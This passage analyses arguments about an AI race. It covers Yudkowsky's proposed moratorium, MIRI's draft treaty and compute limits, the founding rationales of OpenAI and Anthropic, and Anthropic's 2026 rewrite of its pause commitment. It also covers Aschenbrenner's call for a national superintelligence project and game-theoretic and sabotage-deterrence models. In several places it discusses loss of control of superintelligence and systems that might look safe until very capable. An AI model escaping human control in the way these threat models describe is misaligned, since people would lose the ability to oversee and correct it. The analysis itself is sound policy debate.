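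Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

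Some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, which countries should carry out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He said that all laws and treaties rest on force and that he preferred to be honest about what enforcing them involves. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But a reader in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Another reader thought that people whose estimates differ greatly from those of other experts should be wary of extreme measures, but that recommending such measures to governments was less dangerous because governments also hear from other experts.

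Yudkowsky didn't expect any government to adopt his plan. "I expect that we all die," he wrote. He had felt a "tiny flash of hope" when people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, suggested that maybe nobody should build AGI. He thought survival unlikely but still spent his effort on the policy he thought could achieve it. He contrasted this with AI researchers who share his fears but keep building because others would go on without them, which he called a "stupid state of affairs".

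MIRI also changed course. In January 2024, it saw "a glimmer of hope" in how politicians and others had begun to discuss extinction, and it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on (MIRI, 2024). In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

### What the draft agreement would prohibit

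People including members of Congress asked MIRI which laws would help, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was part of the answer. In the fuller version, proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition as the first two members of its governing council.

Signatories would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the article containing this promise is modelled on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories wouldn't have to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they would have to help with reasonable measures to enforce it, or at least not obstruct them.

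The compute limits apply to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in a training run. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. For post-training, in which developers refine an already trained model, the ban would begin at 10²³. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models.

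Nobody would be allowed to keep more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would have to run continuously for two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone hiding a small cluster couldn't quickly train a prohibited model.

Verification would begin with governments searching for existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, inspecting at short notice and relying on spies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on them might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

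The agreement would also restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think compute limits would soon fail otherwise. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, governments could monitor it partly by interviewing them. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal.

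Countries that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other efforts to disrupt the work. The halt might last for decades. One condition for ending it would be that alignment researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years. *New report*, a discussion of the proposal, includes the objection that the agreement has no exit plan, and the reply that its governing body could loosen the rules when developers produced credible evidence of safety.

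Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and would create powers that governments could abuse. They think the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That threat exists only if somebody can control a superintelligence, so this argument should appeal most to readers who doubt the book's thesis.

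The main obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for the agreement when their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Abecassis compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. That comparison holds only if Washington and Beijing both fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

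### "Better us than China" if nobody has control

In TIME, Yudkowsky described superintelligence as a technology with "no true owner" and called anyone who talks of arms races a fool. He answers "better us than China" by denying premise 4, that the rival's success would be much worse than ours. If he is right, premise 2 also fails, because a system that nobody controls gives no country an advantage. He can accept premise 3, since China might well refuse to stop, which is one reason he wanted the moratorium backed by force.

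His answer works only if loss of control is close to certain. If the chance of losing control is the same whoever builds the system, the builder's nationality matters only when someone keeps control. With a 95% chance of losing control, someone keeps it in only one case in twenty, so it hardly matters who builds the system. If the chance is 10%, someone keeps control in nine cases in ten, and anyone who fears a Chinese victory has good reason to care who builds it first. The answer is weaker still if one country would be more careful than the other, because then the chance of extinction also depends on who builds the system.

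Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, as in the nuclear industry. This gives both countries a strong reason to prefer a joint halt to a race, but it doesn't settle what either should do if the other refuses. If the risk is 10%, opponents of racing have to show either that the rival might agree to stop, which would counter premise 3, or that racing adds more danger than it avoids, which would counter premise 6. Scher and colleagues don't rely on unilateral restraint. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

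The case for airstrikes also depends on how likely doom is. One reader of the TIME article thought the plan made sense for someone who considers doom more than 99% likely. But the reader put the probability below 20%, and at that level called the plan "absolutely insane" because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express their fear in private.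 According to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), his warning was the latest in a series of increasingly dire ones from within the industry.

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, but that Anthropic's staff had. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is the same argument as the one for building advanced AI before China, applied to other companies.

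Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Coxon had no shares in Anthropic that would give him a reason to exaggerate its power. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been there for four months and that employees' shares vest after six. But four months is a short time to learn what people at a company believe, and outsiders can't check what colleagues told him in private. Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence because he is a senior employee speaking for himself. Neither man went as far as Yudkowsky, since "could kill us all" is a much weaker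 claim than "would", and both said that current models pose no threat of extinction.

Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he feared what it would do as the pressure grew, because companies in a race have to cut corners. He called for more coordination between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also warned against using fear of OpenAI and China as a reason to go faster.

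## OpenAI and Anthropic, founded because others would build AI anyway

OpenAI's founders originally argued for building AI before Google did. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made the email public. Altman also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and pay the staff as a start-up would.

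Google had bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI, the year before. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a 2017 email collected by Internal Tech Emails, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, reminded Musk of his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Like Andreessen's fears about China, these fears were mainly about who would hold power. They were the basis for premise 4, that the rival's success would be much worse than ours.

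The founders also considered regulation, but put it second. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces a June 2015 exchange in which Altman planned to hold back a letter on regulating AI until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. In November, according to emails that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws would have bound only OpenAI, which launched in December.

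### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company that joins a race only to make sure somebody careful wins should be willing to drop out when another careful competitor is about to win. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

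The promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and whether the odds had passed 50%. Its leaders had founded the company because they distrusted the competition, so they might never find a rival they trusted. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence over the effects of AGI. That gave it a reason to stay ahead until the promise required it to stop competing.

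*Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) still cited the charter's promise to step aside for a safer project as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles without repeating that promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the charter was still on the company's website that June. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before continuing. This is a weaker commitment than the charter's because OpenAI no longer offers to stop competing. But it may be more realistic, since several companies are more likely to pause together than one is to give up its own project for a competitor's.

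### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei and a group of former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had already done much to speed up AI. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several members of the future founding team worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that AI systems improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

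Anthropic wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for. It described the speed of AI progress somewhat as if it were outside the company's control, although Anthropic was one of the companies that would determine it.

Anthropic's main reason for existing was that safety researchers need frontier models. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's own "Constitutional AI", which uses AI to help supervise AI. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic thought that paying to use another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers have to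 study the model's internals and retrain it.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to start another company that sells them. The researchers could have worked inside an existing laboratory, as Anthropic's founders had. Anthropic answered that somebody also had to build an organisation that would put safety research into products quickly while giving priority to safety.

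Anthropic admitted that its research might hasten the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This probably avoided some acceleration, but Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It said its job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could stop development. It warned that such a world might look safe until very powerful systems existed. The alarm would then depend on a company recognising, from ambiguous evidence, that it should give up its own business. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive partly for this reason.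 Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to accelerate, and the essay doesn't discuss those incentives or how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

Amodei (2026) has since tried to answer the second complaint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that he began as a biologist and entered AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to find treatments for disease. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks, and he wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depended on what AI's builders did, so he had to ask how to build it as well as whether to.

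Amodei hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would adopt good safety practices and competitors would copy them to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

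Amodei assumes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. If so, a careful builder may well do more good than someone who stays out. But he takes the number of builders as given, even though he thinks people can change the risk. He concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" but still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

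### Whether the claim made itself true

Musk left OpenAI a few years after helping to found it, and later complained that it had not become the counterweight to Google he had wanted. By 2023, his start-up xAI was offering a rival to ChatGPT called Grok (Fortune, 2023). The claim that others would build AI anyway became more accurate as distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI and people who left OpenAI started two more competitors.

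Competing with Google also took far more money than a nonprofit could easily raise. Musk, in an email quoted by Fortune (2024), argued that only Tesla, his car company, could hope to rival Google. In October 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars". Money on that scale mostly comes from investors who want products, so OpenAI, which was founded to make safer AI than a corporation would, soon had commercial reasons to hurry.

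AI might have kept advancing without the new laboratories. DeepMind was working on AGI before OpenAI existed, and Google could afford to continue. Someone else might have discovered the scaling laws a year or two later. But one determined company doesn't guarantee powerful AI, let alone by a particular date, and a government could restrain one company more easily than four. The new laboratories probably brought powerful AI closer, though nobody can say by how much.

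Suppose, for illustration, that three careless laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 49%. If a careful fourth laboratory with a 5% risk joins them, the total rises to about 51%, because the other three are still operating. The newcomer lowers the total only if its example cuts the risk at each of the others to below about 18.6%. If the extra competition instead raises the risk at each to 22%, the total reaches about 55%. The founders' case therefore depends much more on how they affect competitors than on how careful they are themselves.

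### Grace's argument that people do hold technologies back

Many people who feared AI thought it absurd to try to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) found this odd because some of the same people were trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which seemed at least as ambitious. She argued that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could and often holds back valuable ones out of caution or for ethical reasons.

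One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering. Researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium and then guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though they have no explicit agreement to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies.

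Useful inventions can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody is deliberately holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. At the start of the 1930s, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

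Her examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is valuable as soon as they can, but they are less reliable as a guide to AI. Most of them gave no country a quick advantage over its rivals, and few offered companies profits close to those AI now offers. Human genetic modification is perhaps the best comparison, because it might make a country more competitive but countries with very different cultures have avoided it. Its benefits would take a generation to arrive, though, whereas a better AI model can bring in money within weeks. Grace also lists nuclear weapons. Most countries haven't built them but several have, so they are a better precedent for limiting a technology than for preventing it.

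Restraint can be useful even if it's temporary. Grace criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

She also doubts that AI developers are in an ordinary arms race. In her simplest version of such a race, building weapons costs each player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. She next supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, also 10 units. The average payoffs become:

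| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build. With her payoffs, building is always better when the chance of doom is below 45%, and holding back is always better when it is above 90%. In between, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, so telling everyone that AI is inevitable could start the race. These thresholds come from made-up payoffs, and Grace points out that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. Treating extinction as worse would lower the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because in her model holding back doesn't reduce the risk of extinction once the other player builds.

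In another of her models, a careful developer faces an opponent who puts everything into capabilities. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent is also more likely to misuse a safe AGI. Yet the careful developer does best by giving up the race and working only on safety, because she assumes that half the benefit of that work reaches the opponent. This result directly challenges Anthropic's founding strategy, though Anthropic could reply that safety researchers who don't build frontier models produce little that the winner can use.

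The laboratories' broader reply is that if careful people stay out, careless people will build AI without them. Grace quotes a version from the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. The reply has become stronger over time. By 2026 there were so many capable developers that if Anthropic had closed, the others would have continued and taken its customers. In 2015 there were far fewer, and campaigning for limits might have been a serious alternative to founding another laboratory. The reply is therefore a better reason for Anthropic to keep going than it was for Altman to begin. It also applies only to a company acting alone, since a rule that slowed every developer would not remove the careful ones.

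### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to decide in advance which safeguards a model would need if it developed certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, regardless of what competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

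Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that promise with narrower ones about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. For now, Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
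|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

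Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. The argument for building first applies in that situation, which may also be the most dangerous one. Anthropic would still have to publish a report comparing its risks with its competitors'. If that comparison played a major part in the decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

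Anthropic's central reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described three practical problems. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that stopping the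 best-equipped state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

The announcement also contains the best evidence for the Race to the Top. Within months of the original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California and New York later passed laws requiring developers to publish such plans. Anthropic's example persuaded others to write policies, which is much easier than pausing, but Anthropic admitted that its thresholds hadn't produced the agreement about risk that it had hoped would lead to joint action.

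The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. One executive defended the company by arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But Anthropic had warned about competitive races in "Core Views", six months before it made the promise. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition is the most obvious source of that disadvantage. Still, Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve little if a careless rival were only weeks behind.

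Under the new version, Anthropic promises to pause alone only if it has a significant lead, which gives it a reason to race for one. If several companies adopted the same policy and stayed close together, none would be bound to stop unless all could show strong safeguards. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the top also draws others into a race to superintelligence.

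Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors. It does not prevent Anthropic from pausing voluntarily. In November the company said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, as part of a wider proposal to slow frontier AI development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or could check the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was safe to begin.

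## Aschenbrenner's 2024 call for a national superintelligence project

Unlike Anthropic's founders, who thought a careful company could make the race safer, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought no company should be in charge of superintelligence. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling it until the company fired him. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the US government would take over developing superintelligence to beat China. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time, so he stood to gain if investors believed his forecasts.

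Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* places Aschenbrenner about midway between the doomers and e/acc. Aschenbrenner wanted America to build AI much smarter than people, even though he considered controlling it an unsolved problem. His essay's chapter summaries, which BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces, call the problem solvable but warn that failure "could easily be catastrophic".

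### Why he wanted the government in charge

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with automated research, which he expected to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest, puts superintelligence about one year after AGI. Superintelligent systems would then speed up every other science, including weapons design. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, Aschenbrenner imagines a century of technological progress in a few years and expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s.

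Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war. If a century of progress took five years, a country six months behind would be the equivalent of ten years behind at today's pace.

Spies could erase such a lead overnight, because anyone who copies the file containing a superintelligent model's weights has the model. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China's Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. The forecast is hard to check, since a successful theft may never become public, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, claimed that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out a determined Chinese intelligence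 service. He wants the government to vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure buildings and guard the data centres, and he thinks security alone justifies a government project.

Aschenbrenner also worries that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He compares giving an executive that command to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts the governance arrangements of AI companies, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

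Aschenbrenner suggests that the project could be a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud-computing companies, without outright nationalisation. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

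Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying rests partly on the fear of losing control of AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the greatest danger is a close race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. A comfortable lead would let America pause to check that its systems are safe. He imagines a project whose safety tests have begun to give ambiguous results. Its leaders would like to delay the next training run by three months, but they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he is confident that start-ups would handle it worse.

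Aschenbrenner describes all this as a forecast rather than a recommendation, though he also calls the project "the only sane" option. He applies the claim of inevitability to the government's response rather than to the technology. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* cites electricity, steel, explosives and computing as counterexamples. All are essential to armies, yet private companies developed and still supply most of them, with the government as a customer. The examples show that military importance doesn't by itself lead to a government takeover. But they don't answer his worry about theft, because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying files.

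### What Washington did with the idea

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed policy much. Most American officials wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

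Since then, the government has talked about an AI race more than it has organised a national effort to win it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing it to the Manhattan Project. But the mission is meant to apply AI to scientific research, and the frontier laboratories have remained private companies.

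Other decisions went against Aschenbrenner's plan. The administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in a desperate race for superintelligence would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues add that the mass dismissal of probationary federal employees in early 2025 affected most of those working on AI, including AI safety. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right about it.

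### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if China believed this too, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hackers, might then seem less dangerous to China than letting America finish.

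They see three ways for America to avoid that risk. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then America would have no rival to race. America might hide its project, but the data centres, power supplies and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, which would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead fits none of these, and China would have more reason to attack as that lead grew.

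The project speeds up China's own programme if China can steal American research, and gives China more reason to use force if it can't. Stricter security would also discourage talented people from joining and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

Katzke and Futerman may underestimate a fourth possibility, that China understands the danger but is too afraid of retaliation to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely once an intelligence explosion was clearly under way. Aschenbrenner's plan would be most exposed then, because that is when he expects the lead to matter most.

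Even if nobody attacks, gaining an advantage over every army and every other AI system would probably require extremely fast progress, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI is also hardest to control when progress is fast, because safety methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one a few months later. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumption behind the race raises both the chance of it and the damage that would follow.

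If America did keep control of superintelligence, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. Aschenbrenner expects the Constitution to restrain them, as it now restrains the people who command the armed forces. But generals who refuse illegal orders can restrain a government only if it needs them, and an obedient superintelligence might do their work instead.

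### Why the rivals might both hold back

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As in Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it suspects the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

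Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the same kind of game by revising the payoff table in which racing was always better. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three.

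Both results depend on the judgement that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. A government that wanted to dominate and was confident it could control superintelligence would reject that judgement and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement about racing is therefore largely about how dangerous victory would be.

Even a government that recognises the danger may choose to build. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, America is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, and America considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. America builds, because 10% is less than 20%. Even an imperfect agreement would reverse the decision if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

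Checking that the other side complies is difficult. Arms inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning so many secrets that the inspected country feels less safe. Katzke and Futerman admit that this rules out a treaty on all AI, because military and civilian systems look too similar. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, which would need the largest data centres. But companies also train commercial models in those data centres, and each new model may be a step towards superintelligence. An agreement would probably have to restrict commercial models as well, so countries would have to give up more than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

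### Sabotage as a way to stop the race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think rivals would sabotage any attempt by one country to dominate the others through AI, since such a project would threaten other countries if it succeeded or if its makers lost control of the AI.

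"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, a rival might secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre with malware or, as a last resort, bomb it. If every government expects this, none tries. To keep this stable, the paper recommends that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside. It also recommends that America keep competing, including by making more chips at home and using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces.

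Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These precedents show that leaders consider such attacks, but also suggest that a country might build the weapon without being attacked.

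Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but doubt it would last. Hackers have rarely done severe, targeted damage to a well-defended enemy, even in wartime. As AI helps find and repair weaknesses in software, cyber sabotage could get even harder, leaving only missile strikes. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there. Better algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge data centres. Deterrence also requires leaders to believe in advance that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive enough for a rival to risk war over it, and many don't believe that yet.

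Aschenbrenner wanted the government to protect American data centres against both sabotage and attack. If the theory of MAIM is right, preventing sabotage would make an attack more likely, because China would then have to choose between bombing the data centres and giving up.

### Whether any lead would be decisive

A decisive military advantage would have to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't at its enemy's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways superintelligence might do this, such as tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or building a missile shield that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could frustrate such schemes and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome.

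Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it also weakens the argument for racing. If nobody can predict what superintelligence could do, nobody can be sure that it would disarm a nuclear power, and the possibility of such an advantage is not a good enough reason to risk war and extinction.

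Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea of a single winning moment. If AI improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have only a small advantage over one at level 29. To dominate, a leader would have to get far ahead, and rivals can make that difficult by stealing weights or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Armies also need large numbers of weapons, and factories may take years to produce what an AI system can design in a day.

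An intelligence explosion could put one country far ahead before others caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede this, but reply that such an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would hold the lead.

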